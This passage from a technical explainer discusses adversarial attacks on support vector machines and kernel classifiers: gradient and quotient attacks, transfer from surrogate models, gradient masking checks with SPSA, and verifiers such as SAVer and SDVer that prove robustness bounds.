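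Their remedy is to descend on the quotient f₁/f₂. When both scores are positive, this moves the image in the direction

−∇f₁ + (f₁/f₂)∇f₂

up to a positive factor. The second term raises the runner-up's score, and it gets more weight the farther the runner-up is behind.

On ten-class MNIST with γ = 0.5, plain descent succeeded for 24.4% and 23.7% of images against two SVMs. The quotient attack succeeded for 100% against both, and against three more trained on other subsets. Han and Rubinstein also tried values of γ from 0.01 to 10, and the attack succeeded for 100% of images each time. The images weren't especially hard to alter, since the average ℓ1 change was about 18, roughly what plain descent needed for the minority of images on which it worked.

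The stronger quotient attack reversed the robustness ranking of the two kinds of SVM. Plain descent evaded the linear SVMs every time, while the RBF SVMs with γ = 0.5 appeared far more robust. The quotient attack evaded both kinds on every image, and it needed slightly smaller changes on average for the RBF SVMs (17.4 to 18.1) than for the linear ones (19.3 to 20.9).

On USPS, success rose less, from 38.2% to 71.2%. Han and Rubinstein found that the runner-up's score was always negative on this dataset. Dividing by a negative number flips the sign of the first term, so the attack raises both scores instead of lowering the top one. Turning MNIST digits into a 0 was also difficult because the score for 0 was always negative. They doubled the success rate by first changing the image until the SVM labelled it 6, which always worked, and then aiming for 0.

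The 24% from plain descent partly reflects a poor choice of objective, because plain descent ignored the runner-up class. The quotient attack doesn't work with only two classes, because f₂ is −f₁, so the quotient is always −1 and there is no gradient to follow. The 5.3% for turning a 3 into a 4 was therefore never checked with the stronger attack. A mimicry term or a second run from an image of the other class would have been a natural test.

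### A surrogate that did better than full knowledge

Han and Rubinstein also tested whether attacks built on one of their five MNIST SVMs worked against the others. They had trained each SVM on a different set of 10,000 images, and each served in turn as the surrogate and as the target. They ran the quotient attack on the surrogate for 15 steps. Once the surrogate misclassified the image, the attack reversed direction and raised the quotient, because the top class was now the wrong one. Without this switch, the image would have oscillated around the surrogate's decision boundary.

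The surrogate attack fooled the target on between 65.0% and 72.4% of images, nearly three times the share that plain descent had managed with full knowledge of the same kind of SVM, even though descent had 30 steps and the surrogate attack had 15. However, the scoring somewhat favoured the surrogate attack. It counted a success if the target mislabelled the image within the 15 steps, and a real attacker might need to query the target to learn when that happened.

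The two figures differ because they come from different algorithms, not because one attacker knew the model. The quotient attack succeeded 100% of the time when the surrogate and the target were the same SVM, and 65% to 72% of the time when they were different. Not knowing the model therefore lowered success by about 30 percentage points, whereas comparing plain descent with the surrogate attack would suggest that knowing the model is a handicap.

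Success rates were similar in other pairings. Between 54% and 71% of images crafted on linear surrogates fooled linear targets, against about 40% in earlier work by other researchers. With RBF SVMs as surrogates, 61.3% to 69.1% of images fooled an RBF network, a neural network built from similar functions.

Surrogates can also help against masking, as the one-dimensional example shows. Suppose the target has γ = 100 and the attacker trains a surrogate with γ = 1 on the same two points. Following the surrogate's slope moves the input right, past 0.5, and an input at 0.6 evades the target as well. Carlini and colleagues recommend transfer attacks because the attacker doesn't have to search the target's own, badly behaved score. An attacker with full knowledge of the target can train a smoother surrogate too, so a surrogate attack can outdo a particular white-box algorithm but not the best attack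 available to a white-box attacker.

### Are kernel machines naturally robust?

In November 2026, Yadav and colleagues published a much larger comparison and reached a favorable conclusion. They tested kernel machines, a family of classifiers whose scores are weighted sums of kernel values. Besides SVMs, the family includes kernel ridge regression, which minimizes squared error, and kernel logistic regression, which minimizes the logistic loss. They also tested two variants. Random feature classifiers approximate the kernel with many random waves, and recursive feature machines learn which features the kernel should emphasize.

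Yadav and colleagues compared the kernel machines with fully connected networks and two convolutional networks, the small LeNet-5 and the much larger WideResNet-28-10. They used three tabular datasets and five image datasets: FashionMNIST (clothing), KMNIST (Japanese characters), QMNIST (digits), SVHN (house numbers) and CIFAR-10 (photographs of objects). They picked each kernel machine for its accuracy on unaltered data, not for its robustness.

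They report that kernel machines beat ordinarily trained networks by up to 40 percentage points on multiclass tasks and up to 70 on two-class tasks. The largest two-class lead came from logistic regression with a Gaussian (RBF) kernel, distinguishing T-shirts from bags under an ℓ∞ budget of 20/255. The advantage was small on CIFAR-10. Kernel machines beat fully connected networks in four of five class pairs, by at most about 4 points, and LeNet matched or beat the kernel machines.

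Whether a white-box attack misses weaknesses in an SVM depends on the dataset. The table gives accuracy under projected gradient descent for SVMs with two kernels. The Laplacian kernel, exp(−‖x − xᵢ‖/σ), uses the plain distance where the Gaussian kernel uses its square.

| Dataset | ℓ∞ budget | Gaussian SVM | Laplacian SVM | LeNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | 0 | 89.6% | 90.0% | 90.5% |
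| FashionMNIST | 8/255 | 50.7% | 69.1% | 26.9% |
| FashionMNIST | 20/255 | 8.3% | 34.8% | 0.2% |
| KMNIST | 0 | 93.1% | 90.5% | 95.5% |
| KMNIST | 8/255 | 83.0% | 82.9% | 87.3% |
| KMNIST | 20/255 | 49.5% | 60.4% | 57.6% |
| KMNIST | 40/255 | 3.9% | 11.4% | 4.1% |

Both SVMs clearly outperform LeNet on FashionMNIST. On KMNIST, the Laplacian SVM overtakes LeNet only at large budgets, and the Gaussian SVM trails LeNet at every budget up to 40/255. The KMNIST results are hard to reconcile with the paper's general statement that both kinds of kernel SVM outperform LeNet. The paper also gives two different accuracies for the Gaussian SVM on KMNIST at 40/255, 16.2% in the text and 3.9% in the table of masking checks.

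All these figures depend on how well the attack finds weaknesses. Yadav and colleagues ran two white-box attacks, 100 steps of ordinary projected gradient descent and AutoPGD, and both follow the gradient. They list the second as AutoAttack, an ensemble of several attacks, but used only its AutoPGD component. They concede that attacks designed for neural networks may overestimate the robustness of kernel machines, but think this unlikely because kernel machines should have smooth loss surfaces. However, smoothness does little to prevent this. In the one-dimensional example, the score is smooth at γ = 100, and descent still goes the wrong way.

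### The check for masking

To look for masking, Yadav and colleagues ran SPSA (simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation), a black-box method that Uesato and colleagues had turned into an attack. It estimates the slope from the model's outputs. At each step, the attacker draws a random vector Δ whose entries are all +1 or −1, computes the loss L at two points on either side of the input, and forms

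[L(x + αΔ) − L(x − αΔ)]/(2α) · Δ

The attacker averages this over several random vectors and uses the result in place of the gradient. Carlini and colleagues explain that a gradient-free attack has less information than a gradient-based one, so if it does more damage, that is strong evidence of gradient masking.

| Classifier | Dataset | ℓ∞ budget | Accuracy under gradient descent | Accuracy under SPSA |
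|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian SVM | FashionMNIST | 8/255 | 50.7% | 77.3% |
| Gaussian SVM | KMNIST | 40/255 | 3.9% | 58.9% |
| Laplacian SVM | FashionMNIST | 8/255 | 69.1% | 82.9% |
| Laplacian SVM | KMNIST | 40/255 | 11.4% | 69.2% |
| Laplacian random features | KMNIST | 8/255 | 84.6% | 30.1% |
| Laplacian random features | KMNIST | 40/255 | 71.2% | 8.1% |

SPSA was much weaker than descent against both SVMs, so Yadav and colleagues conclude that the SVMs don't mask their gradients. The random feature classifiers with a Laplacian kernel failed the same check. They looked like some of the most robust models in the study under descent, but SPSA reduced their accuracy to chance for ten classes.

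Yadav and colleagues trace this failure to the random waves. For the Laplacian kernel, the waves' frequencies come from a heavy-tailed distribution, so a few are extremely high. A wave with such a high frequency can dominate the slope while hardly affecting the score. For example, a wave with a height of 0.001 and a frequency of 10,000 adds up to 10 to the slope but never changes the score by more than 0.002. SPSA estimates the slope by comparing two points a small distance apart, and the wave's rises and falls largely cancel over that distance. With α = 0.001, the wave contributes only about a twentieth as much to the estimated slope as to the true one.

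### Could SPSA stall in the same places?

With a narrow RBF kernel, the score has no ripples, but its slope points the wrong way or is nearly zero over a wide region. SPSA can get past that only if its two test points are far enough apart to reach beyond the region. Yadav and colleagues cap α at 0.001, a quarter of one grey level. In the one-dimensional example with γ = 100, SPSA with this α estimates the slope at the point −0.1 as +7.4, the same as the exact gradient, so it also moves left. The estimate changes sign only when α is about 0.6, the distance to the boundary.

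The same holds for images. Changing all 784 pixels by 0.001 moves the input by 0.028 in ℓ2, while an RBF kernel with γ = 0.5 has a width of 2, using Han and Rubinstein's definition of width as √(2/γ). Over a distance that small relative to the kernel's width, SPSA measures the ordinary gradient plus random noise. The noise may occasionally help. Uesato and colleagues cite a proof that SPSA's randomness lets it find the global minimum under certain conditions, but they add that attacks on classifiers don't fully meet those conditions.

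These tests were noisy. Yadav and colleagues averaged over 16 random vectors per step, or 32 for logistic regression. In 784 dimensions, an average over 16 vectors typically points about 82 degrees away from the true gradient. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) describes an SPSA check of a neural network with a batch size of 8,192, which would reduce the angle in 784 dimensions to about 17 degrees. The network kept 64.9% accuracy under SPSA, close to the 61.1% under gradient descent, and the check also compared the two attacks image by image. When SPSA is nearly as strong as gradient descent, its failure to do better is evidence against masking. Against the Gaussian SVM on KMNIST, SPSA was 55 points weaker, so it could have missed a good deal of masking.

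At a budget of 55/255, descent left both SVMs with less than 1% accuracy on FashionMNIST and KMNIST, whereas the masked random feature classifier still had 59.4% on KMNIST. Descent therefore seldom gets permanently stuck on these SVMs. It may still take an indirect path and find evading inputs only at larger budgets than necessary, which would make the SVMs look more robust than they are at small budgets.

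The results for kernel logistic regression are more doubtful. With a Laplacian kernel on FashionMNIST, its accuracy under the descent attack fell only from 33.8% to 26.0% as the budget grew from 32/255 to 55/255. The model could be robust, or the attack may have stalled on the remaining images. Carlini and colleagues advise raising the budget until the attack succeeds on every input, which would help to distinguish the two. In the study's most striking result, Gaussian logistic regression keeps 73.4% accuracy on KMNIST at 40/255, against 28.0% for a LeNet trained to resist attacks. The study reports SPSA results for Gaussian logistic regression only on FashionMNIST and QMNIST, so the KMNIST figure has no SPSA check.

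Kernel width matters here too. For SVMs, Yadav and colleagues searched length scales σ from 0.05 to 6. For a Gaussian kernel, where γ = 1/(2σ²), this means γ from 200 down to about 0.014, a range that includes the values at which Han and Rubinstein's descent failed. In ridge regression with a Laplacian kernel, Yadav and colleagues found that a smaller σ generally gave higher accuracy under descent, and the pattern was less regular with a Gaussian kernel. Narrow kernels might be more robust, but masking would produce the same trend. Yadav and colleagues cite Han and Rubinstein's finding that less smooth kernels increase robustness, but don't mention that the quotient attack in the same paper evaded such SVMs every time on MNIST. A transfer attack from a wider kernel, or an attack that uses only labels, would be a more independent check than SPSA.

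### Earlier, less favorable verdicts

Two works from 2021 had reached the opposite conclusion. Wang (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Simpler Settings*, an MIT master's thesis, found that kernel classifiers and neural networks are "non-robust in similar ways". Wu, Hu and Gu (2021), in *Fast and Scalable Adversarial Training of Kernel SVM via Doubly Stochastic Gradients*, judged an ordinary RBF SVM vulnerable and proposed a way to train a more robust one. Their ordinary SVM distinguished cars from trucks in CIFAR-10 with 75.7% accuracy, which fell to 63.3% under projected gradient descent at 8/255. For the digits 0 and 4, accuracy fell only from 99.5% to 97.8%.

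In Wu and colleagues' tests on cars and trucks, a black-box attack called ZOO, which estimates gradients from the model's outputs, did more damage than descent, probably because it was free to make larger changes rather than because of masking. ZOO cut accuracy to 52.8%, but Wu and colleagues gave the limit of 8/255 only for descent and a simpler one-step attack. They also gave no limit for the Carlini–Wagner attack, a white-box method that looks for the smallest evading change, and it cut accuracy to 47.3%.

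The favorable and unfavorable verdicts conflict less than they seem to, because only the favorable one is relative to another model. A Gaussian SVM that keeps 50.7% accuracy on FashionMNIST at a perturbation size of 8/255 is much more robust than a LeNet with 26.9%, but it still misclassifies about half of the images. Wu and colleagues also used fewer random features to approximate the RBF kernel, 1,024 compared with the 10,000 to 60,000 that Yadav and colleagues used in their multiclass tests. Yadav and colleagues found that Gaussian random feature classifiers become more robust as the number of features grows, so part of the weakness that Wu and colleagues measured may come from the approximation rather than from the RBF kernel.

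## In what sense does a white-box result bound an SVM's robustness?

Researchers often call a white-box result an upper bound, which can mean two things. The first is that a classifier's accuracy under the attack is an upper bound on its robust accuracy, which is always true. The second is that less informed attackers can do no more damage than the white-box attack does. That is true of the best possible white-box attack, but a particular attack may fall well short of the best one, as plain gradient descent did on RBF SVMs with a large γ.

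### Ceilings and floors

Accuracy under attack is an upper bound on robust accuracy, because an attack may miss some of the input changes that cause misclassification. This holds for any attack, white-box or black-box, and even for random noise, although noise usually gives a very high bound.

A verifier works from the other side. It tries to prove that no allowed change alters an input's label. Certified accuracy is the share of inputs that the classifier labels correctly and the verifier proves robust. The verifier may fail on some inputs that are in fact robust, so certified accuracy is a floor:

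certified accuracy ≤ robust accuracy ≤ attacked accuracy

In a hypothetical example, an SVM labels 950 of 1,000 unaltered inputs correctly. A white-box attack evades it on 300 of these and a transfer attack on 250, including 30 on which the white-box attack failed. A verifier proves 480 inputs robust.

| Invented example | Inputs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Correct without attack | 950 | 95% |
| Correct under the transfer attack | 700 | 70% |
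| Correct under the white-box attack | 650 | 65% |
| Correct under both attacks | 620 | 62% |
| Correct and proved robust | 480 | 48% |

Robust accuracy is between 48% and 62%, with 140 inputs undecided. The transfer attack is weaker than the white-box attack, but it still lowers the upper bound by three percentage points.

The ordering holds only if the trained SVM, threshold, inputs, budget, distance and permitted changes are the same for every figure. If an attack succeeds on an input that a verifier has proved robust, either one of these differs or one of the programs has a bug.

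### Does full knowledge guarantee the most damage?

Attackers with the same budget and limits choose from the same set of altered inputs, and knowledge of the model only helps them choose well. An attacker who knows the model can submit any input that a less informed attacker would have submitted, so the best white-box attack does at least as much damage as any black-box attack on every input. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) accordingly treats the black-box threat model as a strict subset of the white-box one.

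This argument doesn't cover a white-box attack that misses the best choice. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) gives an example with neural networks that had undergone defensive distillation, a training method thought to shrink the gradients near the training data. A one-step gradient attack failed when computed on the target itself but succeeded when computed on an ordinary substitute network, regardless of the strength of the distillation. As in Han and Rubinstein's tests, the substitute helped only because the direct attack used full knowledge of the target poorly.

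Such reversals are a sign of masking, and *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) found them in neural networks too. It compared SPSA with three gradient-based attacks, and the networks that departed from the expected order were ones it had identified as masking their gradients. It also describes black-box attacks as unaffected by masking, which is too general. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) notes that a form of masking can also defeat score-based query attacks, and on a narrow RBF kernel SPSA can stall where gradient descent does.

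Demontis and colleagues write that white-box attacks provide "empirical upper bounds on the performance degradation" of a system. This is correct for their linear SVMs, because the search can't get stuck in a false minimum of a linear score. For their RBF SVMs and neural networks, the measured degradation is a lower bound on the worst case, since a better attack could only increase it. It bounds the damage less informed attackers can do only if the search came close to the best allowed input. They started the search from two points, which makes that more likely but doesn't guarantee it. They also derive an inequality in which a surrogate attack never raises the loss by more than a white-box attack does, but they treat the loss as linear in the input. For a curved boundary, "estimate of the worst case" would be a safer description than "upper bound".

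### Where floor and ceiling meet

For a linear SVM with no limits on its features, the closed-form attack also proves which inputs are robust. No change of size ε can lower the score by more than ε‖w‖*, so a malicious input that scores at least that much is robust, and one that scores less can evade the SVM. The same reasoning applies to benign inputs with the signs reversed, so certified, robust and attacked accuracy are equal.

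Ranzato and Zanella (2019), in *Robustness Verification of Support Vector Machines*, show that this agreement survives limits on the features when the budget is in ℓ∞. Their method calculates with intervals instead of single numbers. Take the earlier linear example, with w = (3, 4), b = −5 and x = (3, 1), and let ε = 1.2. The first feature can range from 1.8 to 4.2 and the second from −0.2 to 2.2, so the lowest score is

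3·1.8 + 4·(−0.2) − 5 = −0.4

This is the score of an actual input, (1.8, −0.2), so the calculation has produced a successful attack. But if the features are keyword counts, the second one can't fall below 0. The lowest score is then 0.4, and the same calculation proves that the original input is robust. Anyone who quotes such a proof has to state which changes it covers.

The intervals are exact because each feature appears only once in w·x + b. In the kernel form of the same SVM, each feature appears once for every support vector, and interval arithmetic treats these appearances as if they varied independently. Ranzato and Zanella therefore compute w first.

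Verification can become inexact again when there are more than two classes. A common scheme, one-versus-one, trains an SVM for every pair of classes, and each SVM casts a vote. Ranzato and Zanella give an example with five classes and two possible inputs. Class 1 wins with three votes on both inputs, but it loses to class 5 on one and to class 4 on the other. A verifier that examines each pair separately shows only that class 1 may lose to either. It can guarantee class 1 just two votes and must allow class 5 up to four, so it can't prove that class 1 always wins, even though its result for each pair is exact.

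They find a similar loss for SVMs that compute one score per class and choose the highest. They call this loss unavoidable, which is true for methods that bound each class's score separately. For linear scores, though, Hein and Andriushchenko's formula remains exact because it uses the differences between class scores.

### Proofs for a curved boundary

An attack on a kernel SVM needs to find only one input that works, whereas a proof has to cover every allowed input at once. Hein and Andriushchenko do this by limiting how fast the score can fall. For a two-class SVM and a malicious input, their guarantee says that no change smaller than

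max over R of min( g(x) / S(R), R )

alters the label, where S(R) is the steepest slope anywhere within distance R of the input, measured in the dual norm.

The one-dimensional SVM from the previous section shows how far such a guarantee can be from the true robustness. It has a malicious support vector at 0 and a benign one at 1, and an attacker who starts at −0.1 needs a change of just over 0.6 to be classified as benign, whatever the value of γ. With γ = 1, the score at −0.1 is 0.69 and the slope within the attacker's reach stays below about 1.5, which proves robustness to changes of up to about 0.46. With γ = 100, the score is 0.37 but the slope reaches 8.6, so the proven distance shrinks to 0.04. A narrow kernel therefore weakens both this proof and the attack, even though the boundary stays in the same place.

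That calculation uses the exact steepest slope, which is easy to find in one dimension. With many features and support vectors, Hein and Andriushchenko have to use an upper limit on the slope instead. For Gaussian kernels, they bound the contribution of each pair of training points separately and add the results. They call the resulting guarantee nontrivial but "not very tight".

Interval arithmetic does better on this small example. With budget ε, the input lies between −0.1 − ε and −0.1 + ε. The malicious support vector's term is smallest at the left end of that range, and the benign one's is largest at the right end, so the score can't be lower than

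exp(−γ(0.1 + ε)²) − exp(−γ(1.1 − ε)²)

This is positive whenever ε is below 0.5, for any γ. The proof gives a smaller distance than the true 0.6 because it allows the input to be at both ends at once. At γ = 100, the proof is still much more informative than descent. The transfer attack from a wider kernel finds an evading input at 0.6, a change of 0.7, so together with the proof it shows that the smallest evading change is between 0.5 and 0.7.

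### How SAVer proves an input robust

Ranzato and Zanella built these ideas into a verifier called SAVer. It uses abstract interpretation, a technique from software verification that runs a calculation on a whole set of inputs at once. SAVer may return "don't know", but any label it returns holds for every allowed input. It rounds the lower end of each range down and the upper end up, so that rounding errors don't invalidate a proof.

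They illustrate the method on an SVM with two features and the kernel (x·xᵢ)². Its four support vectors are (8, 7), (10, −4), (8, 1) and (9, −5), with signed weights of about 0.00054, −0.00378, −0.00092 and 0.00417, and b is about 3.33. The SVM classifies the input (5, 1) as positive, with a score of about 1.63. The ℓ∞ budget is 1, so the first feature ranges from 4 to 6 and the second from 0 to 2.

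With intervals, the calculation goes as follows:

1. For each support vector, find the range of its product with the input. For (8, 7) this is 8·[4, 6] + 7·[0, 2] = [32, 62].
2. Square the range, which gives [1024, 3844].
3. Multiply by the support vector's weight, add up the four results and add b.

The final range is [−9.23, 12.74]. It contains zero, so the interval analysis is inconclusive. The lower end is so low because it combines extremes that can't occur at the same input. The product with (10, −4) is largest at the input (6, 0), while the product with (9, −5) is smallest at (4, 2).

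Affine forms keep track of such connections. They write the features as 5 + e₁ and 1 + e₂, where e₁ and e₂ each range from −1 to 1 and keep the same value wherever they occur. The product with (8, 7) becomes 47 + 8e₁ + 7e₂, and its square is

2209 + 752e₁ + 658e₂ + (8e₁ + 7e₂)²

SAVer keeps the linear part and replaces the last term with its range. One extra symbol, eᵣ, collects the errors from all such replacements, so the expression doesn't grow with the number of support vectors. In the sum over all four, the large contributions of e₁ and e₂ mostly cancel:

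1.635 − 0.681e₁ + 0.001e₂ + 0.753eᵣ

The range is now [0.200, 3.070]. It is entirely positive, which proves that the SVM assigns the same class to every input in the square.

These printed figures are slightly wrong because they use the smallest value of each squared remainder at the corners of the square. The term (8e₁ + 7e₂)² is at least 1 at the corners but zero at the centre. With the correct minimum, the range is about [0.13, 3.25] and the proof still holds. The true lowest score in the square is about 0.88, so even the successful proof is quite pessimistic.

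Affine forms aren't always better than intervals. In another of Ranzato and Zanella's examples, intervals give [−4, 16] and affine forms give [−6, 14]. SAVer runs both on nonlinear SVMs and keeps the overlap, which is [−4, 14] in this example.

### What SAVer proved about image classifiers

Ranzato and Zanella trained SVMs with linear, polynomial and RBF kernels on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. They left out the test images that an SVM mislabelled without any attack, about 3% for the polynomial and RBF kernels and 7% for the linear one. Multiplying their percentages by ordinary accuracy therefore gives certified accuracy.

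To compare SVMs with two neural networks, Ranzato and Zanella used the first 100 MNIST test images. They read the networks' percentages off published charts of results from a verifier called DeepPoly. The sigmoid network had received adversarial training, meaning it learned from attacked images.

| ℓ∞ budget | RBF SVM | Polynomial SVM, degree 9 | Sigmoid network | Small network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
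| 0.005 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.010 | 100% | 98.9% | 98% | 95% |
| 0.015 | 100% | 98.9% | 97% | 75% |
| 0.020 | 100% | 97.8% | 95% | 50% |
| 0.025 | 100% | 97.8% | 92% | 25% |
| 0.030 | 100% | 96.7% | 80% | 10% |

The largest budget, 0.030, is a little under 8 of 255 grey levels. The polynomial SVM's percentages are consistent with a total of 90 to 92 images, so each drop is one image. The RBF SVM had no failures in about 100 images, but its success rate over all such images could still be as low as 97%.

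Each percentage in the table depends on both the classifier and the verifier, so the table doesn't show that the SVMs are more robust than the networks. DeepPoly may have failed to prove robustness for many images that are robust. The verifier also affected SAVer's own results. On the same RBF SVM, affine forms proved a significantly larger share of images robust than intervals alone did.

On the full MNIST test set, the RBF kernel had the highest provable robustness of all the kernels. Robustness was harder to prove on Fashion-MNIST, especially when the attacker could repaint a frame around the image. MNIST images have little near their borders, while the clothing in Fashion-MNIST often extends to the edge.

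SVMs trained on more images had lower provable robustness, which Ranzato and Zanella attribute to overfitting. However, more training images usually mean more support vectors, and each support vector adds an approximation to SAVer's calculation, so part of the decline may come from these approximations.

The proofs are cheap. Interval analysis took a few milliseconds per image on average and affine forms at most half a second.

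### A tighter floor from Lagrangian duality

SAVer was the only verification method for SVMs that Urban and Miné knew of when they wrote *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (2021). *Evaluating robustness of support vector machines with the Lagrangian dual approach* (Liu, Gu and Qin, 2023) presented a second, SDVer, which treats the proof as an optimization problem.

They first write the SVM as a small neural network. For an RBF kernel, one layer squares the differences between the input and each support vector, the next adds up the squares and takes the exponentials, and the output is their weighted sum. SDVer looks for the lowest score of any allowed input. Solving that problem exactly is generally too hard, so SDVer relaxes it. It lets the layers disagree, so that an exponential need not match the number that went into it, but charges a price for every mismatch. A real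 input causes no mismatch and pays nothing. The relaxed problem therefore still includes every real input, and its minimum can't be higher than the true one. For an input in the positive class, this gives

relaxed minimum at any prices ≤ relaxed minimum at the best prices ≤ lowest score of any allowed input ≤ score of any altered input that an attack finds

SDVer adjusts the penalty weights, called Lagrange multipliers, step by step to raise the relaxed minimum. Once the minimum is above zero, the original input is provably robust. SDVer also computes the real score of the allowed input that solves the relaxed problem, and stops when this score is within 0.001 of the bound. If the score were negative, that allowed input would be a successful attack.

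Liu and colleagues compared SDVer with SAVer on two-class SVMs for the digits 0 and 1, the digits 4 and 9, ankle boots and bags, and shirts and coats, using the first 100 test images for each pair. With linear kernels, the two verifiers proved the same share of images robust. No sound verifier could have proved more, because SAVer is exact for two-class linear SVMs. With polynomial kernels, SDVer did as well as SAVer or slightly better. With RBF kernels, it proved clearly more images robust on all four pairs. Both verifiers were run on the same SVMs, so those additional images were robust even though SAVer could not prove it.

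Despite the improvement, SDVer may need millions of steps, and Liu and colleagues concede that it has no advantage in speed. It also handles only two classes.

In *The CAISAR Platform*, Alberti, Bobot and colleagues (2025) translate SVMs with linear, polynomial or RBF kernels into a form that neural-network verifiers can process. They tested the translation on one of SAVer's linear MNIST classifiers, using the neural-network verifier PyRAT. PyRAT and SAVer gave the same results on all ten images, proving eight robust and two not. SAVer took 0.035 to 0.053 seconds per image, while PyRAT took 19 to 22 seconds. The test shows that the translation works for a linear kernel, but not whether PyRAT can prove more than SAVer for an RBF kernel, where SAVer is weakest. Alberti and colleagues note that SAVer can check only robustness, while their platform handles many other properties, and that SAVer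 no longer seems to be under active development.

### How far apart are proof and attack?

A certificate also limits the gap between white-box and black-box results. Accuracy under any attack lies between the certified accuracy and the ordinary accuracy, so the results of two attacks can't differ by more than the difference between those figures. On the MNIST images in the comparison with DeepPoly, that difference is zero for the RBF SVM at budgets up to 0.030, so no attack within the budget can succeed on those images, whatever the attacker knows. For the polynomial SVM, the difference is at most three images.

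At larger budgets and on harder data, the distance is unknown, because neither Ranzato and Zanella nor Liu and colleagues attacked the nonlinear SVMs they verified. Results on neural networks offer some guidance. Urban and Miné report that two fast verifiers, Fast-Lin and Fast-Lip, came within a factor of two to three of the smallest evading change on networks with hundreds of neurons, where an exact solver could still compute it. For another method, the discrepancy was significant even on small networks and grew with their size. Such exact solvers mostly need piecewise-linear networks, whereas the exponentials in an RBF kernel are curved.

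The favorable results that Yadav and colleagues published in 2026 have the opposite limitation, since they come from attacks without proofs. Their Gaussian SVM kept 50.7% accuracy on FashionMNIST under gradient descent at 8/255, which is only an upper bound on its robust accuracy. SAVer's proofs on the same dataset concern different SVMs, so they don't provide a lower bound, and the true value could be anywhere from zero to 50.7%.

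## Why does an attack built on a substitute model lose strength?

An attacker without the target's trained parameters can train a surrogate on similar data and attack that instead. The change that lowers the surrogate's score fastest usually doesn't lower the target's score as fast as possible, so the attack wastes part of its allowed perturbation. Demontis and colleagues derived a formula for this loss of strength and tested it on SVMs and other classifiers.

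### The cosine formula

They judge a transfer attack by the target's loss on the altered input. For a malicious input this loss is −g(x), so raising the loss means lowering the score. After a small change δ, the target's score is roughly

g(x + δ) ≈ g(x) + δ·∇g(x)

The attacker doesn't know ∇g and uses the gradient of the surrogate's score ĝ in its place. With an ℓ2 budget of ε, the best change against the surrogate has length ε and points against that gradient:

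δ = −ε∇ĝ(x)/‖∇ĝ(x)‖

Substituting this into the first formula gives

drop in the target's score ≈ ε‖∇g(x)‖cos θ

where θ is the angle between the two gradients. Demontis and colleagues call cos θ the gradient alignment. In a white-box attack the two gradients are identical, so the cosine is 1 and the drop is ε‖∇g(x)‖. The length of the surrogate's gradient cancels out, which means that a surrogate needs the right direction but not the right scale.

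The earlier linear SVM has w = (3, 4), which has length 5, and gives a malicious input a score of 8. If the surrogate's weights are proportional to (4, 3), the cosine between the two weight vectors is (3·4 + 4·3)/(5·5) = 0.96. With a budget of 1.65, the white-box attack lowers the score by 1.65·5 = 8.25 and evades the SVM. The transfer attack lowers it by only 0.96·8.25 = 7.92, leaving a score of 0.08, so the SVM still classifies the input as malicious.

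A transfer attack on a linear SVM needs 1/cos θ times the white-box budget, where θ is the angle between the surrogate's and the target's weight vectors. For example, a surrogate with weights proportional to (1, 0), which ignores the second feature, has a cosine of 0.6 with the target, so the attack needs a budget of 2.67 instead of 1.6. At 90 degrees the attack doesn't change the target's score, and at larger angles it makes the target score the input as more malicious.

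The cosine is the right measure only for ℓ2. Under ℓ∞, the attacker takes only the sign of each feature's change from the surrogate, and under ℓ1 only the choice of feature. The same two surrogates then achieve these shares of the white-box drop:

| Surrogate's weights | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ | ℓ1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 3) | 96% | 100% | 75% |
| (1, 0) | 60% | 43% | 75% |

An ℓ∞ attack built on the first surrogate is as strong as one built on the target, because both of the surrogate's weights have the right sign. Under ℓ1, the surrogate produces a weaker attack than the target does because its largest weight is on the wrong feature.

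The formula is exact if both models are linear and the features are unbounded. If the score is curved, the gradient at the starting point may be a poor guide to the score farther away. Demontis and colleagues note that the approximation can still hold for larger changes if the curvature is small, as it tends to be in strongly regularized models. For an RBF kernel, the budget must be small relative to the kernel's width, √(2/γ). That width is about 14 for γ = 0.01 and 0.14 for γ = 100, so a budget of 1 is small for the first kernel and very large for the second.

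### Target, surrogate and the match between them

Demontis and colleagues identify three factors that affect transfer. One is the size of the target's gradient, which limits what any attacker can achieve with a small budget. Strong regularization usually makes the gradient smaller. In their tests, the average gradient size of an RBF SVM was 0.16 with weak regularization and 0.08 with strong regularization.

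They compare gradient sizes only between models trained with the same algorithm. In their digit experiment, a logistic regression model had the largest gradients but was not the easiest to evade. Rescaling w and b changes the gradient size without moving the boundary, so gradient size means little without the scale of the scores.

The alignment between target and surrogate is the second factor. The third is the variance of the surrogate's loss at a given input x with label y, taken over different training samples:

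V(x, y) = E[ℓ̂(x, y)²] − E[ℓ̂(x, y)]²

Here ℓ̂ is the surrogate's loss. If V is large, the attack may exploit a dip in the surrogate's score that exists only because of the particular examples in its training set. A target trained on other examples probably won't have the same dip.

### The experiment on handwritten digits

Demontis and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish the digits 8 and 9 in MNIST. They trained each target on 5,900 images and each surrogate on 5,900 others with their true labels, so the attacker never queried the target. They attacked 1,000 test images from both classes with ℓ2 perturbation budgets of up to 5 and averaged the results over ten random splits.

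They trained linear SVMs with C = 100 and C = 0.01, and RBF SVMs with C = 100 and C = 1, both with γ = 0.01. Before any attack, these SVMs mislabelled 1% to 3% of the images. The table gives their error rates under attack at ε = 2, and the last four columns are for attacks built on surrogates.

| Target | White-box | Linear, C = 100 | Linear, C = 0.01 | RBF, C = 100 | RBF, C = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
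| Linear, C = 100 | 100% | 27% | 80% | 63% | 76% |
| Linear, C = 0.01 | 79% | 11% | 70% | 51% | 66% |
| RBF, C = 100 | 81% | 6% | 53% | 48% | 58% |
| RBF, C = 1 | 66% | 6% | 50% | 38% | 53% |

For every target, attacks built on the strongly regularized surrogate of each kind (the one with the smaller C) did more damage than attacks built on the weakly regularized one. Matching the target's settings did not help, and the least effective surrogate against the linear SVM with C = 100 was another linear SVM with C = 100.

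That target also had the largest gap at ε = 1. The white-box attack raised its error to 96%, but the attack from a surrogate with the same settings raised it to only 9%. A tester who ran only that transfer attack would have missed nearly all of the weakness. The attack from the surrogate with C = 0.01 raised the error to 28%. When the target itself had C = 0.01, the white-box attack raised its error to 19% and the attack from the best of the four SVM surrogates raised it to 14%, a gap of only 5 points.

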